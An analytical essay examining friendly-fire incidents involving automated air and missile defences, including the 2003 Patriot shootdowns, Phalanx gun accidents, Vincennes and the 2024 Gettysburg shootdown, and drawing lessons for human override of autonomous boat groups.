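Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to destroy nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Patriot works in lower, more crowded air, where misidentification is much more likely. Hawley mainly criticizes the mode for being nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which a crew can influence the software's decisions. When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army advised crews not to use automatic mode. But ballistic missiles leave too little time for a crew to direct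 every step, so crews switched to it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. Hawley believes the mode's apparent success made the Army complacent.

### The Tornado

Tornado ZG710 was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem Air Base in Kuwait at 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003. A Patriot missile hit it at almost 18,000 feet, just after it began its descent. The fullest public account is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry.

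The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals. The missile seemed to be coming straight at them. The Tornado's descent had matched the software's criteria, which covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

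The battery queried the track in Mode 4, an encrypted form of IFF, but received no answer. Ground crew had checked the Tornado's transponder before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that it had answered any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that did not trigger a cockpit warning. Procedures existed for aircraft with failed IFF, but the aircrew did not know they needed to use them.

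Allied aircraft also used Mode 1, an unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. The board concluded that this made the accident more likely. However, if a power failure had disabled the whole transponder, it would not have answered a Mode 1 query either. Two apparently separate checks would then have failed from the same cause, a possibility the published summary does not discuss.

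The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The board thought the poor connection might also explain the missing Mode 1 codes. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, the other Tornado's IFF was working, so a crew with the full picture might have realised that the supposed missile was flying with a friendly aircraft.

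The rules of engagement did not protect the Tornado either. Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in this war, but a battery could fire in self-defence at an anti-radiation missile. Once the software had classified the Tornado as one, the rules allowed the crew to shoot at it. The Tornado was also following the published speeds and heights for its return, but the procedures did not account for where the Patriot batteries were.

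The crew had about a minute to decide. The board believed that if the crew had waited, the Tornado's changing flight path would probably have led the system to reclassify it. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and a real anti-radiation missile might have killed them while they waited.

Other accounts give different times. The Cove reports three minutes between the classification and the Tornado's destruction, which would include the missile's flight. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds for the decision. The figures may refer to different stages, but neither source explains how they were measured.

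The battery's operating mode is also slightly uncertain. Scharre writes that the battery needed human approval for each shot and that an operator accepted the software's mistaken identification. This fits the British summary, which says that the crew launched the missile. But Hawley's account implies that units routinely used automatic mode at the time. If Scharre is right, requiring human approval did not protect the Tornado because the operator had little information apart from the software's classification.

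US Central Command found that the Patriot crew fired in "perceived self-defense" and was not negligent, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Central Command attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's transponder. The British board agreed that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the shooting, but it listed eight contributory factors, most of them outside the aircraft. The board's explanation is more useful because transponders sometimes fail, and the other safeguards should have covered that case.

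The loss resembles a coordination failure in that the Patriot crew and the airmen both followed their instructions, but those instructions were incompatible. It also involved a fault, the broken transponder.

### An F-16 fires on a Patriot radar

Two days after the loss of the Tornado, a Patriot battery locked on to a US F-16, according to SpaceNews. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy missile system and attacked it. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports that the aircraft bombed a radar in response to the mistaken tracking.

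One unit's misidentification led to another's, and the F-16's reaction would have been reasonable if the radar had been hostile. Two autonomous groups on the same side could provoke each other, much as opposing forces can, if each treated the other's radar as a threat.

### The F/A-18 and the order to make launchers ready

After the Tornado incident, some commanders wanted what Hawley calls a "second look" before their batteries fired. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. The software could still track and classify targets but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

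| Mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | No launch | Launch only if the crew authorises it |
| Automatic | No launch | Launch unless the crew stops it |

The mode did not affect whether a missile could launch until someone switched the launchers from standby to ready.

On 2 April, two F/A-18s were returning to the aircraft carrier USS *Kitty Hawk* from the area of Karbala in central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises Central Command's findings on how the error spread, and Hawley describes what the final order did. Together, they suggest this sequence:

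1. One battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile, and the command post classified the track as a missile.
2. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front also detected a missile, apparently heading for it and the unit it was defending.
3. The matching reports made operators at both batteries and the command post "increasingly confident" that the missile was real.
4. The tactical director ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare for a possible shot.
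5. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. With a missile track already in the system, making the launchers ready removed the last barrier, and the first available launcher fired.
6. The F/A-18 was destroyed, and its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

The safeguard failed because the switch that made a launcher ready to fire also gave consent to fire when the battery was in automatic mode. The tactical director intended only to prepare the launchers, and Hawley thinks the director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. The commanders could have kept the safeguard by requiring batteries to change to semi-automatic mode before making their launchers ready.

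The same problem could affect an uncrewed autonomous group. If a commander sends "resume" to 30 idle boats, some may continue a search while others carry out an attack that was waiting for permission. The drone boat that capsized its towboat in June 2025 had a similar weakness, since a message that disabled a lock was followed by an unwanted change of mode. A safer design would require separate permissions to move, prepare a weapon and fire, and would show the commander what each order will do in each vehicle's current mode.

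According to The Washington Post, Central Command instead reported in its summary that the command post ordered the launch of two missiles. But *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) had already given an account close to Hawley's. Robert Riggs, a television reporter, had travelled with the battalion involved, but he left the battery before the shooting and relied on unnamed sources for it. They told him that an officer had ordered the launchers into operation, which "cocked the gun" for an automatic launch. Central Command may have called this a launch order because it resulted in a launch.

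The inquiry also found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, but the public summary did not describe the violations. Without those details, it is hard to judge Hawley's claim that the crews did what the Army had trained them to do.

### What did the radar detect?

Hawley and Central Command also disagree about the track. Central Command found that both batteries had mistaken the F/A-18 for a missile. Hawley writes that electromagnetic interference between radars had produced a false track where there was no object. The Patriot missile, a newer type called PAC-3, switched on its seeker near the end of its flight, searched for the supposed ballistic missile and found the F/A-18 instead.

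Narrower criteria for identifying missiles might stop Patriot from misclassifying aircraft, but preventing false tracks requires a better way of rejecting interference. Riggs reported both problems in the same battalion, including hundreds of false missile tracks. He said the battalion's data recorders were not working, which made an accurate reconstruction nearly impossible. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, also warned that there was often too little data to identify exact causes.

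In either case, the second battery's report was weaker evidence than it seemed. Suppose each battery has a 1% chance of showing a false missile track. If their errors are independent, both will show one in only 1 of 10,000 cases. But if a shared software error or source of interference causes every false track, both will show one in 1 of 100 cases. The second battery's report then adds no evidence that the missile is real, just as boats with the same false satellite position can agree on the wrong location.

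Crews sometimes rejected the software's conclusion. Riggs's sources said that the crew of another battery, about 100 miles to the south, saw the second F/A-18's symbol change from unknown to ballistic missile. Despite orders to launch, its officers checked the flight data and held fire. The next day, the crew of the battery that had fired on White's aircraft saw 15 supposed missiles at once while out of contact with the command post. Its commanders had authority to shoot but no longer trusted the display.

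These decisions support Scharre's argument that differences between people protect against mass failure, because many people are unlikely to make exactly the same mistake. Identical autonomous systems could all fire on the same false track. But the southern battery also had more time because it was further away, so its crew holding fire does not show that the first crew could have done so too.

### Two fratricides in eleven engagements

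Hawley counts 11 Patriot engagements by US units in the war. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two were fratricides, or attacks on friendly forces, a rate of 18%. In 2017 he described all 11 as ballistic-missile engagements, but the Tornado, one of the two fratricides, was mistaken for an anti-radiation missile. Without it, the rate is one in ten.

The rate changes much more if the question is how often Patriot endangered aircraft:

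| Question | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| How many US Patriot engagements hit a friendly aircraft? | 2 of 11 | 18% |
| How many engagements of supposed ballistic missiles did so? | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| How many coalition flights did Patriot shoot down? | 2 of about 41,000 | 0.005% |

The 18% measures how often the target was friendly when Patriot fired, and it depends partly on how many missiles Iraq launched. If Iraq had launched another 89 missiles and Patriot had engaged them all, the rate would have dropped to 2%, but no aircraft would have been safer. The 0.005% is the risk per flight. It understates the danger to aircraft that flew near Patriot batteries, because some of the 41,000 flights probably didn't go near one.

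Eleven engagements are also too few for a precise estimate. If each had the same independent chance of being a fratricide, the 95% confidence interval for that chance would run from about 2% to 52%. The figure is good evidence that Patriot had a serious problem in this war, but it cannot predict the rate in another war.

Even a fairly accurate classifier could be dangerous, partly because there were so many friendly flights. According to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, Patriot destroyed nine Iraqi missiles and did not fire at another six because of where they were expected to land. If the software had mistaken one flight in 1,000 for a missile, it would have shown 41 false missiles and those 15 real ones, so nearly three-quarters of the missile symbols would have been wrong.

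The Defense Science Board nevertheless called Patriot's missile defence a "substantial success". It judged eight of the nine missile engagements successful and the ninth probably so, and found that the attacking missiles caused no damage or deaths. A slower, more cautious system might have spared the two aircraft but let a missile through.

### Design, training or the tactical director?

The Defense Science Board identified three main shortfalls. Mode 4 IFF had performed "very poorly", as it had in many training exercises. Air-defence systems did not reliably share and match their tracks, which could leave a Patriot battery "very much alone". Patriot also operated largely automatically, which suits a heavy missile attack but not a war with about 4,000 friendly flights for every missile it engaged. The board recommended more operator control and safe corridors for returning aircraft.

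A spokesman for Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, told SpaceNews that the report confirmed the system had performed as designed. This is consistent with the board's criticism, which was partly that the design did not fit the conditions.

Hawley puts more weight on decisions made years before the war. Designers automated what they could and left the rest to the crew, without checking whether people could do it reliably. Tests had shown that the software misclassified tracks, but crew training did not cover this. After 1991 the Army also used less experienced crews and trained them less. Hawley says this encouraged automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, and that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

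Hawley had warned about these problems in a 1992 paper. He says a senior specialist on the Army's inquiry later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in the war. This is Hawley's account of his own foresight, but the Defense Science Board independently reached similar conclusions about automation and trust. He concedes that specialists like him can predict what kinds of errors will occur much better than how many there will be or when they will happen.

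The Army's own inquiry agreed with much of this. Its report is classified, but Hawley quotes its criticism of "rote drills" and "blind faith in technology". The inquiry found Patriot too lethal for crews with such limited training. However, it recommended that the tactical director receive a reprimand from a general for not stopping the engagement of the F/A-18, because there was enough evidence after launch to stop it.

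Hawley calls the inquiry's judgment hindsight bias because it relied on knowledge that came only later. Riggs's account gives the inquiry some support. He says a crew could open a data display showing whether a target was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, and the southern battery apparently saved the other F/A-18 by checking its flight data. But the tactical director had less time, two batteries were reporting the same threat, and he had not meant to launch. Even if he could have aborted the missile, a reprimand would not have changed what the order did in automatic mode.

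In December 2004 Central Command announced that no disciplinary action was warranted, so the recommendation apparently was not followed. White's father said he did not hold the soldiers responsible.

CNA (2018) instead treats the F/A-18 shootdown as an example of fallible human judgment. It argues that requiring a person to approve each shot is not enough, and that armed forces should reduce how many decisions people have to make under pressure. In the Tornado's case, planners could have routed aircraft around Patriot batteries, and the crew could have checked the aircraft's transponder after take-off. This is compatible with Hawley's view, since in both accounts much of the remedy comes before the moment of firing. But a person who approves shots can still help if they have independent information and time to use it.

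### What changed afterwards

The quickest change came after the F/A-18 incident, when the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because ballistic missiles often arrive too soon for a crew to get permission. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, so the rule was never tested in combat there. The Air Force still held this authority when Hawley wrote in 2017.

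The Army later replaced the standby workaround with a feature called Weapon Safe. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) explains that operators then had to consent explicitly to an engagement. This addresses the failure of 2 April, because preparing the launchers no longer has to count as permission to fire.

The Army also tested new software alongside a fire coordination centre in the battalion command post, which was meant to give decision-makers a better picture. Training went poorly between late 2005 and the summer of 2006, and Hawley reports that fratricides and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent" in the operational test. Inadequate training may have affected the results, so the test does not show how well the software would have worked with expert crews. The Army's evaluators concluded that using the software required more of operators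 than the training standard prepared them for.

The Pentagon's independent testing office, DOT&E, said in 2005 that evaluating Patriot at battalion level required simulations with realistic types and numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft. A test with only enemy missiles cannot show whether the system will fire on friendly aircraft. Riggs had seen the same lack of realism before the invasion, when a Raytheon trainer could not reproduce the false tracks for crews to practise on.

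The head of Britain's Royal Air Force Strike Command recommended that crews check their IFF with a control authority after every take-off, and that aircraft have a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure. A warning would have let the Tornado's crew use the existing procedures for a failed transponder. The Ministry of Defence said in 2004 that it was carrying out the recommendations.

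By 2017 the Army had accepted that Patriot was not always right and had increased oversight of its engagement decisions. Training included incidents like those of 2003 and taught crews to question the software's classifications. But Hawley thought that courses were still too short and that soldiers changed jobs before they became experts. The Army had bought extra training equipment but had not adopted the more demanding teaching method that he considered most important. Errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

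Hawley also objected that the military requirement for "positive human control" had never been clearly defined. In practice, he wrote, it could mean little more than having someone at the controls. Hawley was an investigator and an advocate of the training reforms, so he had a stake in this assessment. Still, the Pentagon's testing director separately concluded by 2011 that Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

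The crash of a Ukrainian F-16 during a Russian missile and drone attack in August 2024 may also be relevant. A member of Ukraine's parliament alleged that a Patriot had shot it down, but the allegation alone does not establish the cause. To compare the crash with the losses of 2003, investigators would have to show whether a battery fired at the F-16, how the battery's software had classified the aircraft, and which mode the crew were using and what orders they had.

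## What have ships' defensive systems hit by mistake?

A warship may detect a low-flying missile only seconds before it hits, which is even less time than the Patriot crews had in 2003. Many warships therefore carry a gun that can fire without waiting for an order. Against more distant targets, people usually decide whether to fire, and they rely on tracks that several ships and aircraft share by radio. Both arrangements have led ships to hit friendly forces, and a US cruiser also destroyed an airliner. All the ships had crews, but the cases are relevant to autonomous groups because the guns acted by themselves once the crew had switched them to automatic, and the members of an autonomous group would also have to share tracks.

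### Phalanx, a gun that fires by itself

Phalanx is a 20-millimetre gun with its own radars. Early versions fired 50 rounds a second. In automatic mode, it searches for threats, tracks them, fires and checks whether the target is still coming, without a separate order. It evaluates a target by its motion, such as its speed and whether its path could meet the ship. It does not send an IFF query or account for what lies behind the target.

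Crews use automatic mode because missiles are so fast. An Iraqi missile fired at allied ships in 1991 flew at 605 knots, or 311 metres per second, according to Military Wiki's *USS Jarrett (FFG-33)*. Such a missile would cross Phalanx's effective range of about 1.5 kilometres in under five seconds. Rounds that miss can travel several kilometres beyond that range.

In October 1989 the US amphibious ship *El Paso* fired its Phalanx gun at a target drone during an exercise off the American East Coast. The gun hit the drone, then fired again as the wreck fell towards the sea. Some of the rounds struck the bridge of another amphibious ship, USS *Iwo Jima*, killing an officer and wounding a petty officer. Accounts of the incident are short and mostly secondhand, but if they are right, nothing in the gun had broken. The gun is designed to keep firing until the threat is gone, the falling drone was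 still moving fast, and *Iwo Jima* was in the line of fire.

On 25 February 1991, off Kuwait, the frigate USS *Jarrett* hit the battleship USS *Missouri*. TWZ's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* traces the accident to smoke from an oil well that Iraqi troops had blown up on shore. The crew of the British destroyer *Exeter* saw the smoke and warned the other ships of a probable missile. *Missouri* launched chaff, clouds of reflective material that confuse a missile's radar, and the chaff fell between the two American ships. *Jarrett*'s Phalanx, already in automatic mode, locked on to the chaff and fired.

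Military Wiki reports that four rounds hit *Missouri* from two to three miles away and injured no one. It places the incident during a real missile attack before dawn, and TWZ places it during the false alarm that afternoon. TWZ's version is more convincing because it distinguishes the two alarms. In both versions, *Missouri*'s chaff set off *Jarrett*'s gun, which makes this the closest of the Phalanx cases to a coordination failure. Launching chaff and leaving the gun on automatic were each reasonable for a ship acting alone, but together they led *Jarrett*'s gun to fire at the chaff with *Missouri* behind it.

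In the third case, on 4 June 1996, an American A-6 attack aircraft was towing a target towards the Japanese destroyer *Yugiri*, about 1,500 miles west of Hawaii. According to TWZ's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*, the destroyer's crew were supposed to identify the aircraft and then engage the target behind it. The ship's Phalanx gun shot down the aircraft instead, and both airmen ejected and survived. Suspicion first fell on a mechanical failure in the gun, but investigators blamed human error, concluding that an officer had ordered it to fire while the A-6 was still within range.

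American officials said the tow cable held the target about 2.5 miles behind the aircraft, while a Japanese official said 100 metres. At 340 knots, the target would have passed any given point 23 seconds after the aircraft on the longer cable and 0.6 seconds after it on the shorter one. A 23-second gap would have given an officer time to let the aircraft pass before giving the order. If the gap was 0.6 seconds, no one could have timed the order safely, and the planning of the exercise would have been the larger mistake.

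| Ship | What the gun aimed at | Where the error lay | What could have prevented the hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| *El Paso*, 1989 | The falling wreck of its target | The gun worked as built, but a friendly ship was in the line of fire | Blocking fire towards that ship |
| *Jarrett*, 1991 | Chaff | The gun's radar mistook a decoy for a missile, with a friendly ship behind it | Blocking fire towards that ship, or leaving automatic mode when a neighbour launches chaff |
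| *Yugiri*, 1996 | The aircraft towing the target | An officer gave the order too early | A later order, or an identity check before firing |

Ships already block their guns from firing in directions that would hit their own masts. Blocking fire towards a neighbour is harder because the neighbour moves. *Missouri* was about 270 metres long, so from 4 kilometres away it filled about four degrees of the horizon. Blocking ten degrees would have allowed for some error in its position and removed 1/36 of the gun's coverage. But a boat with 12 neighbours in range could lose up to 120 degrees, a third of its coverage, and would need current positions for all 12. An enemy missile could also approach from a blocked direction.

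Later versions of Phalanx have cameras aligned with the barrel, which can help a crew recognise an aircraft. The cameras could also show a ship behind the target, if someone has time to look.

### *Vincennes* and the reused track number

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner flying from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The captain authorised the launch of two missiles while his ship was also fighting Iranian gunboats. He and his crew believed that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards them, but the ship's recordings later showed that the aircraft had been climbing.

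A mix-up in how the ships numbered their tracks may explain part of this error. *Vincennes* exchanged tracks with other ships over a data link, and each ship gave its own number to a new contact. When two ships numbered the same aircraft, the link had to merge the two tracks and keep only one number. Later reconstructions describe this sequence:

1. *Vincennes* detected the airliner and gave it the number 4474.
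2. The frigate USS *Sides* also detected it and gave it the number 4131.
3. The link matched the two tracks and kept 4131 for the airliner.
4. The number 4474 became free and went to a US Navy aircraft far away, which was descending.
5. Anyone on *Vincennes* who still thought of the airliner as 4474 and looked up that number would get the data of the descending aircraft.

This would explain why the crew reported a descent that their own radar had not measured, but it does not explain the whole disaster. The Navy's 1988 inquiry gave more weight to stress and to the crew's expectation of an attack. The crew had also linked the airliner to a military IFF reply that probably came from an aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. In both mix-ups, people applied the equipment's accurate data about one aircraft to another.

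Designers can make the numbering error less likely by keeping each retired number out of use for a while. If a link has 1,000 numbers, uses them in rotation and needs 20 new ones an hour, each retired number stays unused for 50 hours. A link that always assigns the lowest free number could reuse one within minutes. Replies to queries could also include the aircraft's position, which would have shown that the answer was about a distant aircraft.

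Late messages could cause the same mistake in an autonomous group, even though its software would retain any change of track number. Suppose boat A tells boat B to follow track 4474, but the link gives that number to another object before the message arrives. B would carry out the order exactly and follow the wrong object. If the order included the target's position and the time, B could detect the mismatch.

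### *Gettysburg* fires on its own carrier's aircraft

Shared tracks failed again in December 2024, on a much more modern ship. At 11:25 p.m. GMT on 21 December (22 December local time), the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired a missile at an F/A-18F Super Hornet returning to the carrier USS *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The two airmen ejected just before the missile hit, and rescuers recovered them. Within about a minute, *Gettysburg* fired at another Super Hornet, but the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind it. The cruiser also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire.

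The crew had mistaken the jets for cruise missiles from the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that was attacking ships in the area. Fortune (2024) reported at the time that it was unclear how this could happen, since ships in a carrier's group stay linked by radar and radio. TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* described the mistake as even more puzzling because *Gettysburg* had one of the most modern versions of Aegis, the combat system that connects a ship's radar, displays and missiles. *Vincennes* had carried a much earlier version.

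The Navy's redacted investigation, released in December 2025, attributes part of the problem to the preceding months, when the cruiser and the carrier had little chance to practise together. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that a shortage of refuelling ships cut a planned ten-day group exercise to two days. *Gettysburg* was responsible for the whole group's air defence, but it operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. It had rejoined the carrier about three days before the incident.

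*Gettysburg* also took no part in planning that night's strikes on Yemen. Members of the team in its combat information centre, the room where the crew directs the ship's weapons, did not understand when the strike would happen or how the aircraft would return. According to Air Force Times, the carrier's air wing had prepared an air-defence briefing, but the air-defence commander had not fully approved it and some units never received it.

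The reports give this sequence for the night:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 5 p.m. | The carrier launches its strike aircraft |
| About 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m. | Link 16, the data network connecting the ships and aircraft, is down |
| During the evening | The Houthis respond sooner than *Gettysburg*'s crew expected, and commanders reassign some strike aircraft to air defence |
| Before 11:25 p.m. | Aircraft head back to the carrier, and a new team takes over in *Gettysburg*'s combat information centre |
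| 11:25 to 11:26 p.m. | *Gettysburg* fires two missiles at friendly aircraft |
| Until almost 11:30 p.m. | The officer overseeing the battle for the strike group gives no order to stop |

If all these times come from the same clock, Link 16 had been working again for more than two hours when *Gettysburg* fired, so the outage alone can't explain the shootdown. Investigators also found that the network's performance had been "noticeably degraded" for weeks, so some of its data may still have been unreliable after the connection returned.

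### How the aircraft became "unknown"

Radar can measure an aircraft's position and movement but usually cannot show whose it is. The three main ways *Gettysburg*'s crew had of finding out all failed.

TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the investigators' list of intermittent faults in identification friend or foe (IFF). Displays showed out-of-date replies and sometimes omitted replies in Mode 5, a newer encrypted form of IFF. The system also sometimes failed to match replies with tracks in the network that ships use to share radar measurements. An aircraft could therefore reply correctly and still not appear as friendly.

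Link 16 should have provided an independent check. Aircraft on the network regularly report their own position and identity, and the ship matches each report with a radar track. The investigation lists a problem with these reports among the ship's deficiencies. It is unclear from the public accounts whether the reports failed to arrive or the ship failed to match them.

The crew could also have known which aircraft were still in the air. But some radio messages had gone unacknowledged, and observers on *Gettysburg* believed that every friendly aircraft had landed. An unexpected aircraft with no IFF reply and no matching report on the network would look hostile.

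The group also had gaps in its radar coverage. *Gettysburg* had limited its main radar while its helicopter landed, and restored full coverage only shortly before it fired. The radar on the E-2D, an aircraft that watches the airspace for the group, also had problems. These gaps may have made the Super Hornets appear as new tracks close to the carrier, as a low-flying missile would. No public account confirms this, but it would help explain why the crew mistook aircraft approaching to land for missiles.

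The identity failures were especially dangerous because the display still looked complete. Losing radar data leaves part of the screen blank, but when identity data disappear, the system keeps showing the track and labels it "unknown". The crew could not tell from that label whether an aircraft had failed to reply or the system had failed to process its reply.

TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* reports that the strike group had shot down two cruise missiles and two drones that night. Suppose 20 friendly aircraft were also returning, and the crew could identify them only by their IFF (identification friend or foe) replies. If 2% of friendly aircraft didn't show as friendly, an average of 0.4 would appear as unknown alongside the four hostile objects, so about 9% of the unknown tracks would be friendly. If a fault hid half the friendly replies,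 ten friendly aircraft would appear as unknown, and the share would rise to 71%.

The symbol on the screen would be the same in both cases. The crew could interpret it correctly only if they knew the condition of the IFF equipment, and the Washington Times (2025) reports that the team that had just taken over that night was unaware of the fault. A Business Insider report reposted by Ubiratã Online says that early in the deployment the Navy had identified "significant degradation" in the system that lets *Gettysburg* work with other units. The problems affected identification, shared tracking and the coordination of weapons.

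The ship could have tested its IFF during the night by regularly querying a known aircraft, such as its own helicopter. If that aircraft also showed as unknown, the display could mark IFF as unreliable. An autonomous boat would need a similar test. Its software should also store the source and age of each identity, because if it receives only the label "unknown" it will have the same problem as *Gettysburg*'s crew.

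### The correct picture elsewhere in the group

At least one display in the strike group seems to have been correct. According to Air Force Times, the first sign of serious trouble came at 11:25, when the group's lawyer noticed friendly "blue tracks" where the group had previously identified a cruise missile. Someone then called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." A shared picture is useful only if its users act on differences between their displays, and no one resolved this difference before *Gettysburg* fired again.

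For almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement, the strike group's battle watch captain did not order *Gettysburg* to hold or cease fire. Both launches took place in roughly the first minute, so only an order within that minute could have prevented the second. The rest of the delay still left other aircraft at risk. TWZ also reports that people on *Gettysburg* ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. Both accounts could be true, since those calls may have come from people other than the battle watch captain.

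Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes the investigators' conclusion that people across the strike group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident" but failed to provide "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague is making a mistake. The investigators also found that the admiral in charge should have stopped the second shot. The lawyer's observation supports their claim about information, but it came so late that it is weak evidence that there was enough time. A stronger argument for their conclusion is that the ship's crew had known of its IFF trouble for weeks and could have warned each new team.

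The investigators held *Gettysburg*'s captain responsible and called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". They also wrote that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had constrained him, and that his team could not help him regain an understanding of the situation. Air Force Times reports that the Navy relieved him in January 2025, while The Washington Times describes this as the end of a standard two-year tour. The Navy redacted any punishments, so his departure does not show that it disciplined him.

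Public summaries give an incomplete account of the equipment's role. The Navy's summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the error to too little joint training, too little backup on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion across the group, but does not mention IFF or Link 16. The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures contributed, but also reports the IFF malfunction. Better evidence comes from the passages of the investigation quoted by TWZ, which list the faulty equipment among the circumstances that made the decision to fire unreasonable.

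The IFF problem affected other ships too. A senior officer told reporters it was "not just a cruiser issue" and existed "across the board". A second ship could therefore have confirmed the mistaken identification, as the second Patriot battery did in 2003. The Navy says that since the shootdown it has spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis and has started 15 training initiatives. It has not published test results showing how often the corrected software still fails to identify a friendly aircraft.

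A German warship in the Red Sea had made a similar mistake earlier, in February 2024. It misidentified an American MQ-9 Reaper drone and fired at it, but the missiles never reached the drone because the ship's radar malfunctioned.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

The largest recent loss of this kind did not involve a ship, and its cause is still uncertain. US Central Command announced in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot down three US F-15E fighters during the war with Iran. It happened at 7:03 a.m. on 2 March in Kuwait (11:03 p.m. on 1 March US Eastern Time), while Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones were attacking. All six airmen ejected safely.

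Many people took "air defences" to mean missiles fired from the ground. The Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the first reports, then reported that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had fired three missiles at the US F-15s. Reuters could not independently verify this, according to the Greek site Zougla's *Μαχητικό αεροσκάφος του Κουβέιτ κατέρριψε κατά λάθος τα τρία F-15 των ΗΠΑ*. The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* notes that Central Command declined to say whether Kuwaiti aircraft were involved. A fighter on patrol is also part of a country's air defences, so both accounts may be true.

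Some physical evidence fits the newspaper's account. EurAsian Times' *Hornet Downs Eagles! Did Kuwait’s F/A-18 Shoot Down 3 U.S. F-15s* argues that the damage to the aircraft centred on their tails, and that a large ground-launched missile would probably have torn them apart. A former US fighter pilot also thought the crews' survival suggested a small heat-seeking missile fired from behind. Both judgements were based on video and the outcome, without access to the wreckage or any recordings.

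The same pilot called the incident "perplexing" because a fighter pilot should first send an IFF query and then, if no friendly answer comes back, identify the aircraft by sight. The sun had risen by 7:03 a.m., so darkness does not explain a failure to recognise the aircraft. But both checks can fail together, as they did in 1994, when two American F-15 pilots queried two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, misidentified them by sight and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board.

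If one Kuwaiti pilot did fire all three missiles, a single misidentification of the group of aircraft may have caused all the losses. In that case, the losses would be poor evidence of how often Kuwait's defences misidentify aircraft, but they would show how one person's error can lead to several losses. It is not known whether the pilot had a shared picture of the airspace, or whether the F-15Es' transponders were working.

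*Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, September 2026) reported that US Congressional Research Service data listed all three F-15Es as lost to friendly fire. Neither country appears to have published a final report on who fired or why the identity checks failed.

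## Can a person stop an autonomous group in time?

An override is a human command that stops, changes or takes over what an autonomous system is doing. Under supervisory control it is the person's only means of preventing harm, but a stop button alone does not provide it. An override works only if five conditions hold:

1. Someone notices that something is wrong.
2. That person understands the problem well enough to choose the right command.
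3. They have the authority to give it.
4. A working link carries it to every vehicle concerned.
5. Every vehicle obeys, and obeying is safe.

Human intervention failed at different points in past incidents. When *Gettysburg* fired on friendly aircraft, the officer overseeing the battle gave no cease-fire order for almost five minutes. In June 2025, the towboat captain could see the danger but had no control over the drone. The Patriot batteries obeyed the order to make their launchers ready, but the order did more than the tactical director intended.

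If each of the five conditions has an independent 95% chance of holding, the override works only 77% of the time. The communication link is a particular problem for groups. If each of 30 boats has an independent 98% chance of receiving a stop command, the chance that all 30 receive it is 55%. Sending the command three times raises this above 99.9% if messages get lost independently, but a jammer could block all three. The boats therefore need to acknowledge the command to show the operator which ones may still be moving.

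Problems with authority are easier to fix. On military firing ranges, anyone who sees a danger may call a cease-fire. A navy could likewise let anyone at a console stop a group, but allow only a commander to restart it.

### A time budget at 35 knots

A boat at 35 knots travels 18 metres a second, so it crosses 80 metres, the gap in June's separation rule, in about 4.4 seconds. An override that starts with an alert from the boat might take this long:

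| Step | Time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| The boat detects a problem and sends an alert | 1.0 s | 18 m |
| The alert reaches the console | 0.5 s | 9 m |
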